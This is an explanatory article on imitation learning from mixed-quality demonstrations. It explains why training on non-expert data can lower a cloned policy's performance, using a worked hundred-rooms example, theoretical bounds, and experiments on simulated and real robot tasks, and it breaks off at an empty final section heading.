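# Expert-only and mixed-quality imitation learning: why non-expert data can hurt, and how to use it without discarding it

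## Learning from demonstrations when only some come from experts

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of people or other machines doing it. Researchers use it for skills that are easier to show than to put into a formula, such as grasping an object or steering a car. Good recordings are usually scarce. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, set up two typical cases. In one, a point has to cross a two-dimensional maze from a random start to a random goal without hitting a wall. The training data consists of 50 smooth paths from a thorough planning program and 5,000 jittery ones from a program that needs less computation. In the other, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Its training data consists of 50 demonstrations by a person steering the robot remotely and 2,000 trajectories that a motion planner produced in a simulator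 where contact between objects works a little differently.

Expert demonstrations are scarcer because they cost more to produce. A clean robot demonstration requires a skilled operator and a well-tuned controller, while any large collection effort also produces failures and mediocre attempts. Medical data similarly comes from people with different levels of expertise. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) gives the example of treatment records, which come from specialists, experienced general practitioners and less experienced ones.

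Expert data here means demonstrations from a demonstrator whose behaviour the machine should match, who need not be the best possible performer. Non-expert data means demonstrations of lower or unknown quality, which many papers call sub-optimal or supplementary data. Someone with 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jittery ones can train on the 50 alone, which is expert-only training, or on all of them, treating every sample alike, which is mixed training. Most of the research concerns ways to do better than either.

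### States, actions, rewards and what builds on them

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state, s, is the situation in which the system chooses an action. In the maze, the state is the position of the point and the position of its goal. An action, a, is something the system can do in a state. A policy, π, is the rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action a in state s. One run of the task is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H.

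A reward is a number for each step that measures how well the task is going, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when a given policy chooses every action. The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from the same state when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after it. The advantage is the difference between them, Q(s,a) − V(s). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) explains that the advantage is positive when the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. All three quantities depend on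 the policy, so an action that is better than a beginner's average may be worse than an expert's.

One more quantity describes where a policy goes rather than how well it does. The occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t under the policy. Steps are counted from 0, so the factor (1 − γ) makes the entries sum to 1. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected discounted return whatever the reward is, so a learner can imitate the expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure, without knowing the reward. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) credits this view to Ho and Ermon.

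Reinforcement learning needs a reward during training, whereas imitation learning uses demonstrations instead. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by the human expert's job, which is to score the machine's behaviour in reinforcement learning and to perform the task in imitation learning. Researchers still use the reward to evaluate the finished imitation policy, usually by measuring the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's.

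### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrated action as the correct output. It looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable:

maximise Σ log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s,a)

If the policy can set its probabilities separately in every state, the best-fitting policy takes actions in the same proportions as the demonstrations in each state that occurs in the data. A state that never occurs adds no term to the sum, so any behaviour there fits the data equally well. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) build their analysis in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* on such states, where the learner has no information about the expert and has to act arbitrarily. A neural network does somewhat better in practice because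 it generalises from similar states, though nothing guarantees that it generalises correctly.

A policy's own actions determine which states come next, so unfamiliar states tend not to stay rare enough to ignore. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes this problem in ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van from about five minutes of watching a person drive. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the training data contained no examples of the van drifting towards the verge or of the steering that would bring it back. To supply the missing cases, Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering direction to match.

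Compounding error occurs when errors lead to unfamiliar states, which lead to more errors. In a sketch by Rajaraman and colleagues, a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in familiar states, and is lost for the rest of the episode after its first error. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the H − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Summing over t gives an expected loss that never exceeds H and, for small ε, grows like H²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected loss is about half a step in a 10-step episode and about 37 steps in a 100-step episode, or roughly 70 times as much for 10 times the length.

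*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived this quadratic growth as a bound on the loss from cloning. The best-known remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). DAgger runs the partly trained policy, collects the expert's actions for the states the policy reaches, adds them to the dataset and trains again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the loss then grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. But DAgger needs an expert available during training and permission to run a partly trained policy on the task, and many applications offer neither.

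How badly cloning compounds its errors depends on the setting. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that when the expert may follow a different rule at every time step, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as it learns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the reward lost by cloning with the logarithmic objective above grows only in proportion to the horizon if the expert is deterministic, one rule applies at all time steps, and the learner's policy class includes the expert's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss relative to the total available reward did not grow with the horizon.

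Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous. A learner can reproduce a discrete choice exactly, but a learned steering angle is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system by itself damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate actions by removing noise from a random start, can avoid this exponential growth. Plain cloning can too, if the expert's trajectories spread widely enough over the states. The 50 expert demonstrations may not spread that widely, which is much of the reason to use the other 5,000.

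### What the non-expert data may contain

*Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, sets out the standard form of the problem. The learner has a small expert dataset and a much larger non-expert one, neither of which contains rewards. Training is offline, meaning that the learner gets no further trials in the environment. Trials are ruled out because they take time, equipment, energy and human effort to supervise and reset the robot, and a failed attempt may break something, as noted in the survey *Physical AI* by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026).

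Some non-expert actions are good. An inexperienced operator may follow the same overall plan as an expert but handle the gripper less precisely, and a jittery maze path may still take the right turns. Wei and colleagues also built a case with the opposite pattern, in which a robot sorts coloured blocks into two bins. The non-expert demonstrations put every colour in the wrong bin, but the grasping is sound. Quality can therefore vary within a single demonstration, and rating the whole recording as good or bad will then be partly wrong. To use the good actions, a learner has to distinguish them from the bad ones, and without rewards it must rely mainly on their resemblance to the expert data.

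Learning how the environment responds doesn't have that difficulty. Each recorded step shows a state, an action and the next state, and the physics is the same whoever chose the action. A clumsy push that sends the block the wrong way accurately shows where such a push sends it. Hoang and colleagues object to methods that discard non-expert trajectories because they also discard this information about dynamics. Theory gives the objection some support. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that a learner who knows exactly how actions change the state can improve on the quadratic growth of errors, and the exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Non-expert data gives only an estimate of the dynamics, and only for actions somebody tried, so the practical benefit will be smaller than in these theorems.

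Mistakes can also serve as evidence of what to avoid. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) treats mixed-quality robot demonstrations as containing local stretches of error, and uses a value model supervised by retries to give those stretches less weight in cloning. A recording of a bad action with no reward or comment looks just like a recording of a good action, and a cloning objective trains the policy to copy both equally. Identifying mistakes therefore requires some further signal, such as a retry, a ranking of the demonstrators or a disagreement with the expert in the same state.

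### A hundred rooms with two doors

In an example small enough to calculate exactly, a building has 100 rooms, and each episode starts in one chosen uniformly at random. Each room has two doors. The policy picks one, which ends the episode. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The rewarded door varies from room to room without any pattern, so knowing it in one room doesn't help in another.

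The room is the state, the door is the action, and the return is 1 for the rewarded door and 0 for the other. An expert always picks the rewarded door, so every room has a value of 1 under the expert's policy. Under a policy that picks a door by coin toss, every room has a value of 0.5, the rewarded door has an advantage of +0.5, and the other door has an advantage of −0.5. With one step per episode and no discounting, the expert's occupancy measure is 0.01 for each room paired with its rewarded door and 0 for every other pair.

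The learner has 10 expert demonstrations and 10,000 non-expert ones, and knows which are which. Each demonstration records a room and the door chosen, but not the payment. The non-expert demonstrator picks the paying door with probability p, independently each time. Li and colleagues use a similar setup in one of their proofs, where the expert takes an action worth 1 and the other demonstrator takes an action worth 0.

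Now consider cloning from the expert data alone. Ten random draws from a hundred rooms include the occasional repeat. Any given room stays out of all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which leaves an average of 9.6 different rooms in the data. There the cloned policy is always right. In the other 90.4 the objective leaves its choice open, and a policy that picks at random is right half the time. Its expected return is

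0.096 × 1 + 0.904 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

against the expert's 1, an imitation gap of 0.45. No demonstration was wrong, and the policy copied all of them faithfully. The whole gap comes from coverage, the share of the states a policy will meet that appear in its training data. More expert data would close it slowly: a return of 0.95 takes about 230 demonstrations.

The example leaves out two features of real tasks. Because each episode has only one step, errors cannot compound, and the choice of door does not affect which room comes next. The non-expert data therefore contains no useful information about dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning* classifies problems of this kind as contextual bandits. The remaining problem is deciding which recorded choices to trust.

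The non-expert data contains each room about 100 times, but its usefulness depends on p. At p = 0.5 the records carry no information about which door pays. At p = 0.9 the more popular door in each room is almost certainly the paying one, and at p = 0.1 it is almost certainly the one to avoid. A learner who sees only the non-expert records cannot distinguish the last two cases, because in both, about nine in ten visitors to each room choose the same door. With the expert data, the learner can tell them apart by comparing choices in the rooms that appear in both datasets. There are 9.6 such rooms on average, with about 960 non-expert choices to check against the expert's, which is enough to estimate p to within about three percentage points.

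## How non-expert data lowers the performance of a cloned policy

Ten expert records are enough to work out whether the non-experts in the hundred rooms are usually right or usually wrong. Mixed training does not use them for this, because it combines them with the 10,000 non-expert records in a single cloning objective that has no information about who made each record.

### Cloning copies the proportions in the data

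Take a room with 100 records, 80 of which show the rewarded door. If the policy picks that door with probability q, the room adds

80 log q + 20 log(1 − q)

to the objective. The slope of this expression is 80/q − 20/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8. Pushing q higher makes the 80 records slightly more probable and the other 20 much less probable. At q = 1 the expression falls to minus infinity, because the policy then rules out something that happened 20 times. Always picking the rewarded door would be the best behaviour in this room, and it is also the worst possible fit to the data.

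The same calculation works in every state. If state s occurs n(s) times in the data, and action a follows n(s,a) of those times, the best-fitting policy is

π(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s)

Li and colleagues start their analysis of mixed training from this formula. Counting the two sources separately turns it into a weighted average:

π(a|s) = w(s) × (expert's proportion) + (1 − w(s)) × (non-experts' proportion)

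Here w(s) is the expert's share of the records in state s. The weights depend only on how many records each source has there, not on their quality. In a room with one expert record and 100 non-expert ones, w(s) is 1/101. If the non-experts chose the rewarded door 80 times, adding the expert's record raises the policy's probability of choosing that door from 0.80 to 0.802. Training on the expert's record alone would have made the policy choose it every time.

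### Mixed training in the hundred rooms

With 10,010 records, every room appears about 100 times, so coverage is no longer a problem. The expected return of the mixed policy is simply

η + (1 − η)p

where η is the expert's share of all the data, here about 0.001. At p = 0.8 mixed training scores 0.80 and easily beats the 0.55 of expert-only training. At p = 0.4 it scores 0.40 and loses.

These results combine two effects of mixed training. In the 9.6 rooms that the expert demonstrated, the policy's probability of being right falls from 1 to p. In the other 90.4 rooms, it changes from 0.5 to p. At p = 0.8, the first effect lowers the overall result by about 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.27. At p = 0.4, both effects lower it.

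More expert data favors expert-only training, because adding non-expert data then worsens the policy in more rooms and improves it in fewer. With 100 expert demonstrations, expert-only training covers 63 rooms on average and scores 0.82. Mixed training at p = 0.8 still scores 0.80, since 100 expert records among 10,100 hardly change the proportions in the data. Expert-only training begins to outperform mixed training at 93 demonstrations.

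A common fix is to give the expert dataset more weight in the objective. Wei and colleagues object that a policy fitted to a mixture stays biased even with the best weights, as the rooms example illustrates. Suppose the ten expert records together count as much as the 10,000 non-expert records. At p = 0.8, the policy now picks the rewarded door with probability 0.98 in the expert's rooms. Nothing changes in the remaining rooms, because every record there comes from a non-expert. The overall score rises from 0.80 to 0.82 at p = 0.8, and from 0.40 to 0.45 at p = 0.4. Even more expert weight cannot raise the score at p = 0.4 above 0.46, while dropping the non-expert data gives 0.55. Li and colleagues instead weight each record separately by how expert-like it looks.

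### Bounds for longer tasks

For episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Li and colleagues give upper bounds on the imitation gap. For expert-only training the gap is at most of order

|S|H² / N_E

and for mixed training it is at most of order

(1 − η)(V(π_E) − V(π_β)) + |S|H² log(N_tot) / N_tot

|S| is the number of states, N_E the number of expert episodes and N_tot the number of all episodes, so η = N_E/N_tot. V(π_E) and V(π_β) are the expected returns of the expert and the non-expert over a whole episode. "Of order" means up to a constant factor. The analysis assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the policy can set its probabilities separately in every state, and that each episode in the dataset comes from the expert with probability η and otherwise from the non-expert.

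The expert-only bound comes from Rajaraman and colleagues and is based on the risk of meeting a state that is missing from the data. If a state occurs with probability q at a given step, the probability that it is absent from all N_E demonstrations and then occurs in a new episode is q(1 − q)^(N_E). This product is small for common states, which the data almost certainly contains, and for rare states, which hardly ever occur. It never exceeds about 0.37/N_E. Summing over all states gives a risk of order |S|/N_E per step. Errors then compound over the episode, which introduces a factor of H².

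The N_tot term in the bound for mixed training is the same kind of estimation error, except that the policy imitates the mixture and learns from all the data. The term has a logarithm because the mixture is random even if each demonstrator is deterministic. It approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

What remains is (1 − η)(V(π_E) − V(π_β)), and Li and colleagues show that it is exactly the gap between the expert and a perfect copy of the mixture. Imagine all the episodes in the dataset running side by side. In each state, at each step, the cloned policy acts like a randomly chosen member of the group that happens to be there. It therefore moves on to the next states in the same proportions as the group does, and over the whole episode it visits every state-action pair as often as the dataset does on average. Expected return depends only on those frequencies, so

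V(π_mix) = ηV(π_E) + (1 − η)V(π_β)

Subtracting this from V(π_E) gives the remaining gap. The gap depends on η, the expert's share of the data, but not on the total amount of data, so collecting ten times as much expert and non-expert data leaves it unchanged. Collecting only more non-expert data lowers η and makes the gap slightly larger.

When the horizon H is long, this gap can be large even if the non-expert differs only slightly from the expert. If their action probabilities differ by at most ε in any state, their returns can still differ by order H²ε, for the same reason that errors compound in cloning.

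Li and colleagues construct a task in their Proposition 1 to show that the loss can occur. An episode starts in a random state and stays there for all H steps. One action earns 1 at each step and every other action earns nothing. The expert always takes the rewarded action, and the non-expert always takes the same wrong one. The expert's return is H and the non-expert's is 0. A policy that copies the mixture perfectly has an expected return of ηH, where η is the fraction of the data that comes from the expert. With 10 steps and 1 per cent expert data, that is 0.1, compared with the expert's 10.

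The proposition guarantees only that, with a moderate amount of data, mixed training loses at least half of (1 − η)H. The factor of one half accounts for states missing from the dataset, where the policy has to guess. Guessing can do better than copying demonstrators who are nearly always wrong.

### What the bounds say about the break-even point

Setting the two bounds equal gives an unreliable estimate of the break-even point, although the trend it predicts is plausible. When η is small, the estimate is roughly N_E = |S|H² / (V(π_E) − V(π_β)), so expert-only training should win sooner when the non-experts are worse and there are fewer states. In the building at p = 0.8, the formula gives 100/0.2 = 500 expert demonstrations. Including the explicit constant of 4/9 from Li and colleagues' proof for expert-only training lowers this to 222, but the exact calculation gave 93.

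An upper bound limits how badly a method can do, but the method may do much better. With 10 expert demonstrations, the expert-only bound with its constant allows a gap of 4.4 in a building where the largest possible gap is 1. The matching lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues doesn't settle the comparison either, because it shows only that each learner does that badly on some task, which need not be one where mixing hurts.

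The theory proves that mixed training can do worse than expert-only training. On the task from Proposition 1, the mixed-training gap stays at or above (1 − η)H/2, while the expert-only gap shrinks towards zero as expert data accumulates, because the expert-only bound holds on every task. Li and colleagues say they do not claim that mixed training is always worse, and their bound also allows mixed training to do better when the two demonstrators are close in quality.

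### Taking the most common action

All of this assumes that the policy samples its actions with the probabilities it has learned. Many systems pick the most probable action instead, which changes the results in the building completely. With about 100 records per room, a modest majority is a reliable one:

| Non-expert picks the rewarded door with probability | Return when the policy samples | Return when it takes the most common door |
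|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Expert-only training with 10 demonstrations scores 0.55 in every row. At p = 0.8, the majority is nearly always right, so mixed training also beats the 0.82 that expert-only training reaches with 100 demonstrations. At p = 0.4, the majority is nearly always wrong, so mixed training turns a mediocre policy into a very poor one.

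The improvement from taking the majority depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the non-experts are right 80 per cent of the time because they all know the right door in 80 rooms and all choose the same wrong door in each of the other 20. Their average return is the same as before, but the door chosen most often is wrong in those 20 rooms however many records there are, so taking the majority does no better than sampling.

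In tasks with several steps, a policy that picks the most common action at each step may not reproduce the most common behaviour overall. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines language models that learn from a mixture of short answers and long worked solutions. If the model always picks the most probable next token, its accuracy is no better than chance when fewer than a third of the demonstrations are long, and perfect otherwise. This threshold comes from the model's choices at the first two tokens.

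### Mixtures that beat every demonstrator

A cloned policy can outperform everyone who contributed to its data by favouring the actions they choose most often. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved when this is possible and demonstrated it in chess. They assume that all demonstrators face the same situations equally often. A policy that samples from the learned mixture then gets the average of the demonstrators' returns, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. Lowering the sampling temperature removes this limit by shifting probability towards the likeliest actions. If always taking the likeliest action beats the best demonstrator, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

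One case they prove is a single good demonstrator who sometimes acts at random. The random errors are spread over all the actions, so the right action remains the most common. Another case is several demonstrators who are each competent in a different part of the task and act randomly elsewhere. In the building, two visitors might each know a different 50 of the 100 rooms and toss a coin in the rest, so each scores 0.75 alone. If both record equally often everywhere, about three quarters of the records in every room show the rewarded door, and a policy that picks the majority door is almost always right.

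Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on the moves of human games from the chess site Lichess, without including any information about the players' strength. One model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players rated up to 1300, and a third's from players rated up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, while the 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training data.

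The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players blunder at different moments, so a vote removes most of the blunders. The explanation for the third model is more tentative. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, and they suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500 player, but that this pattern does not hold between 1500 and 2000. A vote would not remove errors that most players at a given level share.

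In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20 per cent of the facts in an invented knowledge base and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' texts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer, but stayed near the experts' own 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. The correct answer can be the most common one even when each expert is right only one time in five, because the experts' errors are spread over many possible wrong answers. This would not work if each question had only two possible answers, since the wrong one would then be more common.

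Abreu and colleagues also describe how a policy cloned from a mixture can outperform its demonstrators without any vote, even if non-experts share their misconceptions. The demonstrators have to record more often in the situations they understand. If the two visitors who each know 50 rooms make nine tenths of their recordings in those rooms, a policy that samples from the mixture scores 0.95, against 0.75 for either visitor. The result that sampling only averages the demonstrators doesn't apply here, because it assumed that everyone records in the same situations. In a second experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy with experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they wrote mainly about what they knew.

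### Averaging conflicting actions

Robot actions are usually numbers, such as joint angles or target positions, and a common training objective is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. The mean of the recorded actions in a state minimises this error. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which is about driving, warns that the mean may be an undesirable action when the demonstrations fall into separate groups. Suppose a wall has two doors, one metre to the left and one metre to the right of its middle, and the policy has to output the point to walk to. If 80 of 100 records point to the right-hand door and 20 to the left-hand door, the mean is 0.6 metres to the right, and the policy walks into the wall, which no demonstrator did.

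*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) presents four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes each. A policy trained with an averaging objective took the invalid middle route in all four and never succeeded. The same happened on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in either of two ways. Another policy there learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Blending the options therefore does much more harm than leaving one out.

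It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct options per state in five standard simulation benchmarks. It was little more than one in all five, and the averaging policy was competitive on them. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of policy on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both. Policies that can represent several options did clearly better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. In the same paper, replacing such a policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success from 0.97 to 0.95 on one task, 0.99 to 0.97 on another and 0.80 to 0.76 on the hardest.

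These results make averaging an unlikely explanation for most failures on the usual benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about data in which non-experts consistently contradict the expert, such as data from a robot that has learned to put blocks into the wrong bins, because such a dataset contains two distinct options by construction. If the non-experts are only jittery, averaging helps, because their deviations to the left and right cancel and the mean may be close to what the expert would have done.

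### Policies that cannot fit everything

The bounds assume that the policy can fit each state separately. In a neural network, states share parameters, so fitting one can disturb another. Suppose the policy cannot tell two rooms apart, and the rewarded door is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. The data contains one expert record from the first room and 100 non-expert records from the second. A policy that samples its actions will choose the right-hand door with probability 100/101 in either room, so it will usually fail in the first room even though the non-expert data contains no mistakes.

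Smooth networks also have difficulty representing distinct options. Datres and colleagues proved that a policy that turns random noise into actions can give substantial probability to many widely separated options only if small changes in the noise can cause large changes in the action. Otherwise, the policy drops some options or produces actions between them. On their two tasks with 16 routes, policies of this general kind found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37 to 52 per cent of attempts.

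Pooling data from different demonstrators can itself lower performance. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found that a dataset drawn half from better and half from worse robot operators had to be 13 per cent larger than the separate values of the two groups' data would predict. Pooling data from two good operators also lowered success, so bad actions are not the only cause. Different styles may be harder to fit together.

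### Non-experts who visit different states

Wrong actions do the most harm in states that the expert also visits, because those are the only states where they compete with the expert's actions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved two results about this in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, an earlier version of the same work. If the non-expert behaves exactly like the expert, the imitation gap shrinks with the total amount of data. If the non-expert never enters a state that the expert visits, mixed training has the same bound as expert-only training, however bad the non-expert's actions are. In the building example, if the non-expert recorded only in an annexe that the expert never enters, the policy would learn bad actions there but still score 0.55 in the hundred rooms.

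That condition is strict because it has to hold from the first step. A non-expert robot usually starts from the same position as the expert and goes wrong later. If its own wrong move takes it off the expert's path, the dataset records that move as an action in an expert state, and cloning will copy it. A few such records can do more damage than a long stretch of poor actions in states the expert never visits.

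## Experiments that compare expert-only training with training on everything

In theory, either approach can win, so the answer for a particular task has to come from experiments. As baselines for their own method, Hoang and colleagues trained several standard algorithms twice, once on the expert data alone and once on everything. Each approach won some of these comparisons, even though they all drew on the same data.

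### One expert trajectory and 35,000 noisier steps

The tasks come from two simulators. In the five MuJoCo tasks, a body such as a four-legged robot or a humanoid learns to run, walk or hop in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the four Panda-gym tasks, a robot arm reaches for a point, pushes a cube, picks up and places a cube, or slides a puck to a target, in at most 50 steps. Each MuJoCo task has a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps, along with 10,000 non-expert steps from a better demonstrator and 25,000 from a worse one. The corresponding Panda-gym datasets have 100, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

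Hoang and colleagues created the non-experts by adding random noise to the expert's actions. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert about 100, and averaged them over five runs, each with a new sample of demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn show the contrast most clearly. IQ-Learn, a form of inverse Q-learning, infers a Q-function rather than copying actions directly. The reward implied by that function must make the demonstrated behaviour look better than any alternative.

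| Task | Cloning, expert-only | Cloning, mixed | Inverse Q-learning, expert-only | Inverse Q-learning, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −3.2 | 13.2 | −3.4 | −6.1 |
| Ant | 6.4 | 47.0 | −3.4 | −58.2 |
| Walker | 0.3 | 63.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hopper | 8.3 | 22.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 1.3 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Reach | 13.9 | 16.3 | 97.7 | 5.7 |
| Push | 8.2 | 9.0 | 26.3 | 8.3 |
| Pick and place | 3.7 | 4.4 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
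| Slide | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the MuJoCo tasks, mixing in non-expert data raises behavioral cloning's score from 2.6 to 31.1 and lowers inverse Q-learning's from −0.8 to −12.7. Nearly all of that drop comes from Ant. On the other four tasks, inverse Q-learning had learned almost nothing from the expert's trajectory, so the extra data could not make it much worse.

The Panda-gym results are better evidence of harm. On Reach, inverse Q-learning almost matches the expert when trained on 100 expert steps, but adding the non-expert data lowers its score to 5.7. A plausible reason is that the algorithm treats all demonstrated behaviour as optimal, and 15,000 of the 15,100 steps are noisy, so it infers a reward that mostly fits the noise. SQIL, another method built on Q-functions, also does worse on Reach with all the data, scoring 8.0 compared with 22.1 on expert data alone.

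The gain for cloning is weaker evidence for mixing than it seems, because most of it comes from having 35 times as much data from reasonably good demonstrators. Cloning from the non-expert data alone averages about 29 on MuJoCo, so adding the expert's trajectory raises the average by only about two points. Giving each dataset a fixed weight based on its quality raised the average only from 31.1 to 31.9.

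These non-experts' mistakes also suit cloning, because random jitter tends to average out. The jitter also pushes the body off the expert's usual path, so the data includes the expert's corrections, with some noise added. Pomerleau had to create such examples artificially for his van. Data from a human beginner who always grasps an object in the wrong place has neither benefit.

Hoang and colleagues also tested methods designed for mixed data, which did not reliably beat mixed cloning. DWBC and DemoDICE give more weight to expert-like samples in the non-expert data. On MuJoCo they averaged 21.0 and 12.1, both below mixed cloning. TRAIL, which uses the non-expert data to learn the dynamics, averaged −1.0. On Panda-gym, where mixed cloning averaged about 7, DWBC reached 41.7, while DemoDICE and TRAIL stayed below 10. Hoang and colleagues attribute the poor results of DWBC and DemoDICE to the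 absence of expert-like demonstrations in the non-expert data. Their own method, SPRINQL, averaged 78.3 on MuJoCo and 68.2 on Panda-gym, on datasets they had designed.

### Human operators of different skill

Human demonstrations are a better test than demonstrations from an expert with added noise. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) supplied much of the data for later comparisons. It tested six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, using human demonstrations of varying quality, and released the datasets as robomimic. Several of the simulated tasks come with 300 demonstrations by six operators at three levels of skill. The data includes skill labels, so researchers can train on demonstrations from the better operators, the worse ones, or all of them.

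All 300 of those demonstrations succeed at the task. The less skilled operators are slower and less consistent, but they still get the can into the bin or the nut onto the peg. Robomimic therefore tests whether clumsy successes are worth imitating, which is a milder problem than learning from people who make the wrong decisions.

Labels for whole operators are also coarse, because a good operator sometimes performs badly and some demonstrations by weaker operators may cover situations that nobody else recorded. Several groups have tried scoring each demonstration separately, training on the highest-scoring ones and comparing the result with training on everything.

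### Scoring a demonstration by its effect on success

The most direct score is the change in the policy's success rate when one demonstration counts for slightly more in training. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define it as the derivative dJ/dε, where J is the expected return and ε is a small extra weight on the demonstration. Measuring this by retraining would take one training run per demonstration. They estimate it instead with an influence function, a standard approximation from statistics:

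influence = −∇J · M⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the policy's error on the demonstration, so extra weight on that demonstration would push the policy's parameters in the direction −∇ℓ. M is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. The product with ∇J shows whether the resulting change in the parameters raises or lowers the return.

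Nobody knows ∇J exactly, because it depends on the environment. Agia and colleagues estimate it by running the trained policy and recording which attempts succeed. For each action in those runs, they calculate how much a given demonstration raised or lowered that action's probability. They add the effects from successful runs and subtract those from failed runs. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made successful behaviour more likely, whether or not it looks skilful.

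With 100 trial runs per task, the effect of discarding low-scoring demonstrations differed across three robomimic tasks. On Lift, about 15 per cent of the data was enough for the best performance. On Transport, which uses two robot arms, removing part of the data raised success. On Square, where the robot puts a nut on a peg, removing almost any demonstration lowered success. Agia and colleagues suggest that poor demonstrations do more harm when a task demands precision, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

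The results also suggest that the demonstrations that look most skilled are not always the best training data. Another selection method, DemInf, scores demonstrations by the statistical dependence between states and actions. On the robomimic data, it kept the demonstrations with the best skill labels. Policies trained on CUPID's selection did at least as well as those trained on DemInf's, even though CUPID's selection had lower skill labels.

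Competent demonstrations can hurt a policy when they are poor guides to the situation at test time. In TuckBox, a real-robot task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. When trained on demonstrations selected with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts. Selection with DemInf did not help, because it rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower in quality.

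In a second real task, the robot had to pull out a book, and the background colour in the demonstrations tended to occur with one pulling direction. The policy trained on everything learned this accidental association and succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 attempts. Selection removed examples that reinforced the association and raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

Both tasks were built to contain a specific flaw that selection could remove. They show that discarding successful demonstrations can help a lot, but they don't show how often ordinary datasets have such flaws.

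### Scoring without trial runs, and scoring from trial runs alone

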